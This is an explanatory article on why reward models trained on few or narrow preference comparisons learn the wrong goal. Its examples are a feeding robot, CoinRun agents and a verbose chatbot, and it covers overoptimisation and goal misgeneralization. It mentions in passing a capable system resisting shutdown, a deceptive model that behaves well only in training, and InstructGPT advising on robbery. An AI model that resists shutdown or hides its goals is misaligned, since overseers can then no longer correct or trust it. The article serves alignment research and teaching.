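# Objective robustness of reward models trained on limited data

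## What a reward model is and what "limited data" means for it

A reward model is a learned function that takes a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a short clip of a robot moving, and returns a number estimating how highly people would rate it. Developers train AI systems against these numbers when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. Most people can tell a clear summary from a muddled one, but could not define clarity for a computer. If the reward model gets the goal slightly wrong, the system may competently pursue the wrong goal. Objective robustness means that a system keeps pursuing the intended goal in situations that differ from those in training, whereas capability robustness means only that it stays competent there. Objective robustness depends a good deal on the data used to train the reward model.

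The policy is the rule or model that chooses actions or writes responses, and training adjusts it to earn reward. The true reward is how the designer intends outcomes to be scored, and people know it exactly only in artificial experiments. The reward model estimates the true reward, usually from comparisons. Each comparison is one label recording which of two behaviours a judge preferred.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

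*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work with modern neural networks. Human judges watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, usually in three to five seconds. Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted in a simulated world while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. The second picked pairs of clips from that behaviour and sent them to a judge, and the third kept refitting the reward model to all the answers so far. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

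Developers of language models call the same idea reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and usually run the stages in sequence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives three steps: train a language model to follow users' requests, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. According to a statistical survey with the same title (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), engineers usually build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final output layer with one that produces a single number. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer, but no such check exists for helpfulness or tone. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, fits the policy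 to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but keeps the same assumption about how judges choose.

### The Bradley-Terry model

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It treats each option as having a hidden score r and turns two scores into a probability:

P(judge prefers B to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

For a clip, r is the sum of the scores of its individual steps. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(B)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons give no information about the absolute level of reward.

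Fitting means choosing the reward model that makes the judges' recorded choices most probable. In practice a training algorithm minimises a loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of

−log P(judge prefers the option that the judge in fact chose)

Suppose a robot arm is learning to feed a patient. The spoon stops 3 cm in front of the mouth in clip A and 2 cm in front in clip B, and the reward model scores the clips −3 and −2. The gap between the scores is 1, so the predicted probability that a judge picks B is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the judge picks B, and about 1.31 if the judge picks A. If 100 judges compare the clips and 73 choose B, the average loss is 0.58. Widening the gap to 2 raises the average to 0.67, because the loss for the 27 judges who chose A grows sharply, and shrinking the gap to 0 raises it to 0.69. The average loss is lowest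 when the predicted probability matches the share of judges who chose B.

### Too few comparisons, or comparisons from too few situations

"Limited data" can mean a small number of comparisons. It can also mean poor coverage, where there are plenty of comparisons but they represent only some of the situations in which the reward model will have to work. The two problems look similar because both leave the reward model wrong in some cases, but more labelling affects them differently.

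A small sample makes the estimated reward gap unreliable because judges are noisy. With ten judges instead of 100, the vote on the spoon clips might easily come out 6 to 4 or 9 to 1, which would imply a gap of 0.4 or 2.2. A thousand judges would typically put the gap within about 0.07 of its true value. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating the probability for one moderately contested pair to within ten percentage points takes between 28 and 97 labels, depending on the confidence required. Open datasets usually have one label per pair, which can hide disagreement or indifference. In MultiPref, which has four labels for each of its 10,461 pairs, about 26% of annotations are ties, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). A reward model can still be fitted to such data because it pools evidence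 across similar pairs, and collecting more labels of the same kind averages out the noise.

They need not cure poor coverage, and the feeding robot shows why. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The intended score is minus the distance, −|d|. Give the reward model two inputs, the distance |d| and the signed position d, with a weight on each:

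score = −w₁|d| − w₂d

If every clip shows the spoon in front of the face, |d| equals d and the score is just −(w₁ + w₂)d. The labels can establish that the weights add up to 1, but not how that total is split between them. So the intended model (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) and a mistaken one (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1) predict every label equally well. But for a spoon 3 cm behind the mouth, the intended score is −3 and the mistaken one is +3, which is higher than the score of 0 for actual feeding.

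For a reward model that is a weighted sum of features, Liu and colleagues give the information from one comparison as p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ, where Δφ lists the differences between the two options' features and p is the predicted probability of the choice. When two features always change together, comparisons give no information about how to split the weight between them, however many there are. The split then depends on something other than the data, such as the starting weights or the penalty that engineers add to keep weights small. In the spoon example, a standard squared penalty would divide the weight evenly, and every position behind the mouth would score 0, the same as feeding.

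The claim is "need not" rather than "cannot" because real data are rarely this clean. If one comparison in 10,000 happened to show a spoon behind the head, 700 comparisons would probably include none and 50,000 would include about five, which is very few useful labels for that much labelling.

The example simplifies a real result. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model for a simulated feeding robot on 52,326 comparisons. The model predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but it had learned the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, because the spoon approached from the front in most of the training clips. The robot optimised for this reward carried the spoon towards the head and even behind it. They call it reward misidentification when a learned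 reward predicts held-out comparisons well but a policy that optimises it behaves badly by the true reward. The held-out test did not reveal the error because its clips came from the same source as the training clips.

### How optimisation changes the situations that matter

A reward model can be wrong about behaviour that its training comparisons don't cover. These errors do harm mainly because the training algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. This produces distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met later, even if nothing in the outside world has changed.

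To limit the movement, developers usually subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from that of its starting policy. For each response that the trained policy writes, one takes the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and then averages. The result is zero when the two policies are identical. With a penalty of strength τ, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Liu and colleagues set out:

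new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score / τ)

Because the shift is exponential, a response that scores 5 points above an ordinary one has its odds against that response multiplied by about 148 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.5. If the starting policy produced the higher-scoring response once for every 10,000 ordinary responses, the policy trained at τ = 0.5 would produce it about twice as often as the ordinary one. The comparisons were collected from the starting policy, so they may never have included anything like the higher-scoring response.

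Best-of-N produces a similar shift without further training of the policy. The system draws N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all unflawed responses. A held-out test of 1,000 comparisons would contain about two such responses, so they would barely affect measured accuracy. Best-of-10 would deliver a flawed response about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, and best-of-1,000 about 63%. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure here, because the reward model needs to be accurate on the responses that optimisation selects. Further optimisation becomes overoptimisation when the true reward stops rising while the reward model's score keeps climbing.

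Christiano and colleagues saw an early case in the Atari game Pong. In one variant of their experiment, they gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, when the policy was still poor. The resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played volleys that went on indefinitely. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also notes that if a policy explores badly, its clips are all much alike, and a person can convey very little by comparing them. Language-model developers have drawn the same lesson about continued feedback. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that the best comparisons come from the current model or a closely related one, although he notes that the evidence for this is thinly documented. Coverage therefore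 depends on the policy, and a dataset that covers the starting policy well can cover the optimised one badly.

### How large the datasets are, and what labels cost

Preference datasets have grown from hundreds of comparisons to tens of millions, mostly through machine labelling. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's open datasets, for which at least three people judge each pair. Lambert counts that series as the largest recent release of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, which is part of the training mixture in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025). For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people verified a small core of the data, then language models and earlier reward models labelled and filtered the bulk. Ordinary research still uses smaller datasets. *RightDiff* (2026) pools four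 public sources, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collects votes from users who spent at least a minute trying out two competing websites.

| Year | Data | Comparisons | Judges | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated robots, per task | 700 | People | Christiano and colleagues |
| 2017 | Atari games, per game | 5,500 | People | Christiano and colleagues |
| 2022 | HH-RLHF (chat) | about 160,000 | People | Lin and colleagues |
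| 2023 | UltraFeedback (chat) | 340,025 | GPT-4 | *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | People | Wang and colleagues |
| 2025 | HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | People | Wang and colleagues |
| 2025 | SynPref-40M | 40 million (26 million kept) | Mostly machines | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
| 2026 | Training pool for a current reward model | about 109,000 | Mixed | *RightDiff* |
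| 2026 | Arena Webdev Preferences | 6,858 | Website users | *Interaction-as-a-Judge* |

A dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage. HH-RLHF is four times the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is only in English and that its responses come from a narrow selection of models, weak by 2025 standards. HelpSteer3-Preference, their own dataset, spans 14 programming languages, but it has roughly 3,400 coding comparisons in Python and about 90 in Bash, the language of command-line scripts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is an extreme case, with 31,250 human annotations on just 50 prompts. It used so few prompts in order to study how much people disagree, but a reward model trained on those labels would learn from only those 50 prompts.

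Human preference labels are scarce in large part because they are expensive. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each, because judging two short clips is quick. A typical comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference, by contrast, requires reading around 6,000 characters, and the science questions require annotators with relevant degrees. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human label on a summarisation task cost $0.67 and one from a language model cost $0.06. As of 2026, Lambert gives a cost of $1 to more than $10 for a human comparison and under one cent for a machine's, and describes a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as small. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate of around $8 million for the comparisons alone for Meta's Llama 2.

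Prices like these push developers towards machine labels, which Lambert describes as low in noise and high in bias, whereas human labels are high in noise and low in bias. Cheap labels are a good way to enlarge a small sample, but they improve coverage only if developers also widen the range of prompts and responses that the machine judges. Any systematic error in the machine's judgement also repeats across all the labels it produces.

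## How a failure of objective is told apart from a failure of capability

The feeding robot that carried its spoon behind the patient's head moved skilfully to the wrong place, which is a failure of objective. A robot that dropped the spoon halfway would also leave the patient hungry, but that would be a failure of capability, and engineers would have to fix something different. Research on robustness mostly recorded both as a fall in score when the situation changed. Since 2019, a small literature has tried to separate them, mainly in agents.

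### Two axes of robustness

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed measuring robustness on two axes, roughly capability and alignment. The proposal grew out of work on mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions serving some objective. Training selects such a model because it does well by the designer's objective in training situations, but in new situations it may simply break, or it may competently pursue a different objective. The score falls in both cases, but Mikulik thought the competent failure more dangerous, because a capable enough system might resist attempts to shut it down. On this view, extra robustness can do harm, and designers might prefer a system that becomes totally confused in a new situation to one that competently pursues the wrong objective. Mikulik conceded that neither axis had an obvious measure.

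In 2020, Evan Hubinger defined capability robustness and objective robustness in terms of a system's behavioural objective, the goal it appears to be optimising for, judging by what it does. A system has capability robustness if it performs well on its behavioural objective in new situations. It has objective robustness if pursuing that objective perfectly would also serve the objective used in training.

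Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and their co-authors then looked for the failure in real trained agents. In their 2021 preprint, they used Hubinger's term and took the behavioural objective to be the goal that best predicts what a system does. The conference version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replaced "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization", a name proposed by Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Langosco and his colleagues changed the term to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and to keep the field from using two terms for the same thing.

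Their formal definition has two parts. The policy must earn low reward in the new situation, and a goal must explain its behaviour better than a fixed mechanical rule does. To test the second part, they calculate how probable the observed path τ is under each kind of explanation:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

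Here η is the weight given to each goal or rule before seeing the path. Goal misgeneralization requires p_agent to exceed p_device on average. In a small grid maze, Langosco and colleagues moved the goal and considered a policy that still walked to the old location. They calculated a 99.99% probability that this policy was pursuing a goal, compared with about 7% for a policy that got stuck when the starting point moved. The method needs a sensible list of possible goals and becomes impractical in large environments, so Langosco and colleagues relied on watching the agents and on follow-up tests in their main experiments.

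### Agents trained on a correct reward

Those experiments used modified versions of Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still ran and jumped well, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level. For comparison, their conference slides show a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

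The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels. They counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Randomising the coin's position in even 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

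An agent can hit a coin by accident on its way past, so they also estimated how often a policy that ignored the coin would hit it. Agents trained with no randomised levels missed the coin slightly less often than such a policy would. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. When they varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the training levels, their agent learned to find it anywhere.

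A further CoinRun test examined the two learned parts of the training algorithm, an actor that chooses moves and a critic, which is a learned scoring function that estimates how much reward will follow from each position. The critic gave high values to positions near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the position beside the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The two parts had learned different wrong targets from the same correct reward. An actor might therefore learn the wrong policy even with a correct scoring function.

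Two maze experiments varied which cue the agent could mistake for the goal. In the first, a mouse searched for cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then placed the training cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In the second maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way.

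In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys, uses up one to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests, so keys are useful only as a means. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely went out of its way for keys it could never use. It sometimes also tried to collect the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

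### When the failure can occur

Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for a failure of objective. First, training must be varied enough to produce skills that work in new situations. An agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail for lack of capability. Second, there must be a proxy, meaning another goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are common in practice, but they do not guarantee the failure. Whether it occurs depends on a third condition, that the model and training algorithm favour the proxy. They may do so because the proxy uses simpler features or provides reward more often, as keys do compared with chests.

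Shah and colleagues extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and add the requirement that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, makes it perform the task well. If tuning doesn't help, they classify the failure as one of capability.

One of their examples uses an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often has a partner that knows the order, and it learns to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced its partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed competently and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a score of 0 or 1, so the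 competent failure was worse than the incompetent one. In another example, which involves no reinforcement learning, the researchers prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked dialogues about expressions containing two unknown quantities. Given "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was before answering.

Researchers built most of these cases to show the failure, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so the cases provide little evidence of how common it is in ordinary systems.

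### Minimax regret

The CoinRun result suggests adding training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy, but designers may not know which levels those are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary to look for them. Regret is the gap between the return a policy earns in a level and the best return possible there. The adversary selects levels where regret is high, and the policy trains to reduce it.

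Their first theorem shows why ordinary training can fail. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and training stops once a policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the true goal from the proxy, meaning levels where pursuing the proxy can reduce the true return by more than C. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy meets the stopping condition but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If β is the share of separating levels in deployment, that policy's average true return there falls short of the best possible by more than βC.

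For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 1,000. A mouse that ignores cheese and goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so it passes. If 90% of deployment mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each by ignoring it, its average loss is more than 0.45.

A minimax-regret policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. A policy that can observe which maze it is in could in principle act optimally in every one, so this minimum is zero. Any policy within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in each maze, and hence in any mixture of mazes, which is the second theorem. The mouse that ignores cheese fails the test because the adversary can put all the weight on mazes where ignoring cheese gives a regret above 0.5.

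The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish that the mouse can mistake for the goal, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels misgeneralised until that share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner task at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The most robust method was an adversary that edited existing levels and used an exact calculation of the best possible score. It worked at every non-zero share tested in all three worlds.

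In practice, developers have to estimate the best possible score from experience. With such an estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, because the agent rarely earned a high score by chance in the levels that mattered. The method also assumes that training can reach separating levels and that the reward is reliable there. A reward model trained on limited data can easily be unreliable in those levels.

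### Can anyone separate goals from competence?

A CoinRun agent that passes the coin may have reaching the end of the level as its objective, or it may have the coin as its objective and be very bad at detecting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and tries to explain this policy with a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into actions. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore its reward and output that policy.

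A preference for simple explanations does not rescue the observer. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three trivial explanations that are about as simple as any that fit:

- The person values nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person takes whatever action gives the most immediate reward, and is rewarded for exactly the actions they take.
- The person is penalised for exactly the actions they take, and always picks the action with the worst immediate reward.

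Every sensible explanation (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R) of similar complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. A chess player who loses may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human biases needs much more detail, so a search for the simplest account would tend to reject it. Resolving this requires assumptions about what people value or how they reason, which observation cannot supply.

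Commenters on *2-D Robustness* cited this result as an objection to the two axes. One reply was that researchers can do more than passively observe a system. They can fine-tune it or change its prompt and see whether the missing skill appears, much as the definition used by Shah and colleagues requires. Some cases are also clear without a general theory. If a robot plans by searching for high reward and fails because the search is too weak for a new environment, its reward can be read in the code, so it is natural to call the failure a lack of capability. In systems with a separate reward model, part of the split between objective and capability is built in, because engineers can query the reward model without observing the policy.

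The same difficulty arises in the human comparisons used to train the reward model. If judges regularly pick the longer of two answers, they may value length or they may be making a consistent mistake, and the labels are the same in both cases. The Bradley-Terry model treats departures from a judge's true preferences as random noise, so a reward model fitted with it learns a consistent mistake as if it were a preference.

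Hubinger's definitions have a related weakness. If one infers a system's behavioural objective by assuming that whatever it does is optimal, then a robot stuck in a corner has the objective of being in the corner, and no system can fail in capability. Measuring capability against the designer's goal creates the opposite problem, because every incompetent system would then also count as having the wrong objective. The distinction works only with an outside standard for what counts as a mistake. Many researchers therefore treat the two failures as ends of a spectrum, with clear cases of objective failure, such as CoinRun, near one end.

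### Goals inside the model, or behaviour in new situations

A second dispute is over whether an "objective" has to be stored inside the system. In the objective-focused approach, associated with Hubinger, designers first write an objective that would be good in every situation, then make sure the model's internal objective matches it. In the generalization-focused approach, associated with Shah, designers start with good behaviour in training, then try to ensure the system behaves acceptably everywhere else.

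Supporters of the first approach point out that a deceptive model could behave perfectly throughout training, so only knowledge of its internal goal would reveal the problem. Such knowledge would also help predict behaviour in untested situations. Critics reply that a trained model may contain no explicit goal, only a collection of habits that worked in training. The second approach does not assume an explicit goal and can draw on existing statistical theory. But it still needs information about what designers want outside the training situations, because a training score affects a model only through the cases it scores.

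The experiments do not settle the choice between the two approaches. Langosco and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated mesa-optimisation, and Shah and colleagues use a definition that does not require an internal representation of a goal. The generalization-focused approach is easier to apply to reward models because researchers can check a model's scores in new situations whether or not anything inside it counts as a goal.

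### Can a goal be wrong if training never ruled it out?

The agent trained on yellow lines had no way to learn whether its designers cared about colour or shape. Langosco and colleagues accept this, and say that chasing the gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) generalizes the problem. Suppose two goals have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the second goal is very bad by the first. An agent that competently pursues the second goal everywhere will behave optimally by both goals in training, so training cannot rule it out, but it will do very badly by the first goal in the new situation. The lemma proves that training may produce such an agent, but not how likely this is.

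One reply is that "wrong" here means a mismatch with the designer's intention, not a fault in the learner. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as correct but underspecified. In CoinRun the intention is easy to establish, because the game's code rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is.

The failure can also occur when the training data is only partly ambiguous about the goal. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, and test episodes lasted 200. The agent had earned reward for apples and never for shields, so its experience contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. After destroying the monsters, it still collected too many shields and too few apples. An agent trained on 100-step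 episodes did not have this problem.

Sometimes the designer's intention is unclear. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained from human comparisons to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. This could be goal misgeneralization, if most training questions were innocent and the model simply learned to be informative. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the labellers might have preferred the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. Settling it would require knowing how the labellers judged such answers.

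### Three failures in a system with a reward model

A reward model scores behaviour and does not act, but it can still learn the wrong target, and this happens before the policy learns anything from it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for a reward model's reliance on spurious correlations in its training data, and treats goal misgeneralization as something that happens in agents. Tien and colleagues make the same distinction. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where the correct reward was present throughout the agent's training, whereas in their own experiments the learned reward was at fault.

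An example from Shah and colleagues shows how whether a failure counts as one of objective or of capability can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. Both times she chose the only non-stop flight, which happened to leave at night. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 also predict both choices, although they imply that she likes expensive night flights. The assistant then has to choose between a non-stop day flight costing 5 units and a non-stop night flight costing 9. Alice's own weights give these flights scores of −5 and −12, so she would take the day flight. The mistaken weights give scores of 5 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight.

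Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization because the assistant as a whole received correct feedback and learned the wrong goal. Within the assistant, the part that picks the highest-scoring flight worked perfectly, but the learned reward was wrong. The reward model's failure to generalise is therefore also a badly specified reward for the policy that optimises it. Analysing the parts separately is more useful for fixing the error, and gives three possible failures.

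| What went wrong | Which policy the training reward scores higher | Typical sign | Likely effect of more optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model learned the wrong target | The bad policy | High learned reward, low true reward | Behaviour gets worse |
| The policy learned the wrong target from a correct reward | The expert policy | Skilled pursuit of another goal in new situations | Helps if training includes situations that separate the goals |
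| The optimiser failed to achieve a correct target | The expert policy | Clumsy, stuck or erratic behaviour | Often helps |

The main diagnostic question is whether the learned reward scores the badly behaved policy above an expert one. Tien and colleagues first check that the reward model predicts held-out comparisons well, which makes a shortage of data or a failed fit a less likely explanation. They then train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and score both with the learned reward. If the badly behaved policy scores higher, the optimiser has worked and the learned reward is the wrong objective. This happened in all three of their simulated tasks.

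In the simplified feeding example, the reward model is at fault because it scored a spoon behind the head above actual feeding, while the intended reward ranks feeding higher. If a robot trained on the intended reward still carried the spoon behind the head, we would look for the fault in the policy or the optimiser. Langosco and colleagues use a similar contrast to separate goal misgeneralisation from a misspecified reward. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well by the reward it trained on, while a misgeneralising agent scores badly.

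The test is more informative when the learned reward ranks the bad policy above the expert than when it ranks the expert first. In the second case, the reward may still overrate some third behaviour that the optimiser has not yet found. The test also needs an expert policy for comparison. Researchers can easily train one in a simulation with a known true reward, but may not have one for open-ended tasks such as giving advice. A low score for the bad policy also doesn't show which of the other two failures occurred. To find out, researchers have to vary the situation, as in the experiment with the permeable wall, or check whether brief further training brings out the intended behaviour.

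A wrong diagnosis can lead to a remedy that makes the failure worse. Minimax regret can correct a policy that has learned the wrong target from a correct reward, but its adversary uses the reward to find where the policy falls short. With the mistaken feeding reward, a robot that stopped at the patient's mouth would have positive regret, because it could score more by going further. The adversary would keep selecting such situations, and training would push the robot to carry the spoon behind the head more reliably.

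## What mathematics shows about learning a goal from few comparisons

The feeding robot learned the wrong goal because two features, distance and signed position, agreed in most of its comparisons. A simpler example shows how easily this can happen when comparisons are few. Suppose judges want correct answers from a chatbot and do not care about length. Correctness is 1 or 0, and length is a number of paragraphs with no upper limit. The correct answer is one paragraph longer than the wrong one in 98% of pairs and one paragraph shorter in the other 2%. Length is a spurious feature, meaning that the preferred answer is usually longer but judges do not prefer it for its length. Only the 2% of pairs where the features disagree can show that judges are not choosing by length.

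The chance that n randomly chosen pairs include no disagreement is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 36% for 50 pairs and 5% for 150. Consider a reward model with a weight on each feature:

score = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × length

If the features always agree, the two answers in every pair differ by 1 in both features. A training algorithm that starts with both weights at zero changes them by the same amount at every step, so both end at the same value, w. A correct answer of one paragraph scores 2w, and a wrong answer of three paragraphs scores 3w. The model fits the training choices as well as the intended model does, but it scores the wrong answer higher.

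A handful of disagreements may not be enough to correct this. Pairs where the features agree give information only about w₁ + w₂, and pairs where they disagree only about w₁ − w₂. Suppose the true weights are 1 for correctness and 0 for length, so that judges choose the correct answer 73% of the time. A set of 150 pairs contains three disagreements on average. If it contains exactly three, there is about an 18% chance that judges chose the longer, wrong answer in most of them. The fitted model then gives length more weight than correctness.

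With 10,000 pairs there would be about 200 disagreements, and the typical error in the weight on length would fall to about 0.08. That error would barely affect accuracy on similar pairs. But if the weights are 0.92 on correctness and 0.08 on length, a wrong answer that is 12 paragraphs longer outscores a correct one, and an optimised policy can easily write 12 more paragraphs. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 would take 64 times as many comparisons, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. A wrong answer would then need about 100 extra paragraphs to outscore a correct one. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on how far optimisation can push the spurious feature.

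### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Many rewards usually fit the same comparisons, and some of the differences between them do not matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for which ones do. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

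f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, any two rewards that the data cannot tell apart must lead to the same result.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number passes this test when the goal is to find the best policy. Potential shaping also passes. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount rate, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(start). The total reward of every path from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of those paths doesn't change.

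Other ambiguities are harmless in one environment but harmful in another. Suppose an action leads to result A or result B with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for A and 0 for B have the same average as rewards of 2 for each, so an expert in that environment would make the same choices with either set. If A becomes 90% likely, the averages become 3.6 and 2. Rewards of −125.5 for A and 129.5 for B also average 2 at equal odds, but they average −100 at the new odds. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if a method learns only from an expert's policy, the learned reward can have any expected value for actions whose consequences have different probabilities in the new environment. The proof requires a reward that can depend on what happens after the action.

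Comparisons can do better, because a judge can compare A and B directly. Suppose judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and give unlimited labels on every possible fragment of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that these labels determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the training environment. The rewards of transitions that are impossible there remain undetermined, which matters if those transitions become possible later. If judges see only complete paths from the starting states, the labels also can't determine potential shaping or the reward of any transition that no path can reach.

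The result depends on judges making mistakes. How often they choose the worse option shows the size of the gap in reward between the options, whereas perfectly consistent judges reveal only an order. Suppose two possible rewards for three outcomes, listed from worst to best, are 1, 2, 2.5 and 1, 2, 10. Both give the same order. But a gamble with equal chances of the worst and best outcomes averages 1.75 under the first reward and 5.5 under the second, so the gamble is better than a certain middle outcome, worth 2, only under the second.

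These theorems assume unlimited data of the right kind, and Skalse and colleagues leave small datasets to future work. Their test is still useful for the chatbot. If the policy can write only short wrong answers and longer correct ones, the reward favours a correct answer however its weight is split between correctness and length, so the ambiguity is harmless. Once the policy can write long wrong answers, the split can affect whether the favoured answer is correct. Optimisation can therefore make an ambiguity harmful even if the data stay the same. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when each resolves something the other leaves open. Within one environment, most of the kinds they examine leave similar ambiguities, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

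### How accurate a reward must be

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for a given data distribution, optimising a reward model with a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret. But no fixed level of error is low enough for every distribution, mainly because optimisation causes distribution shift.

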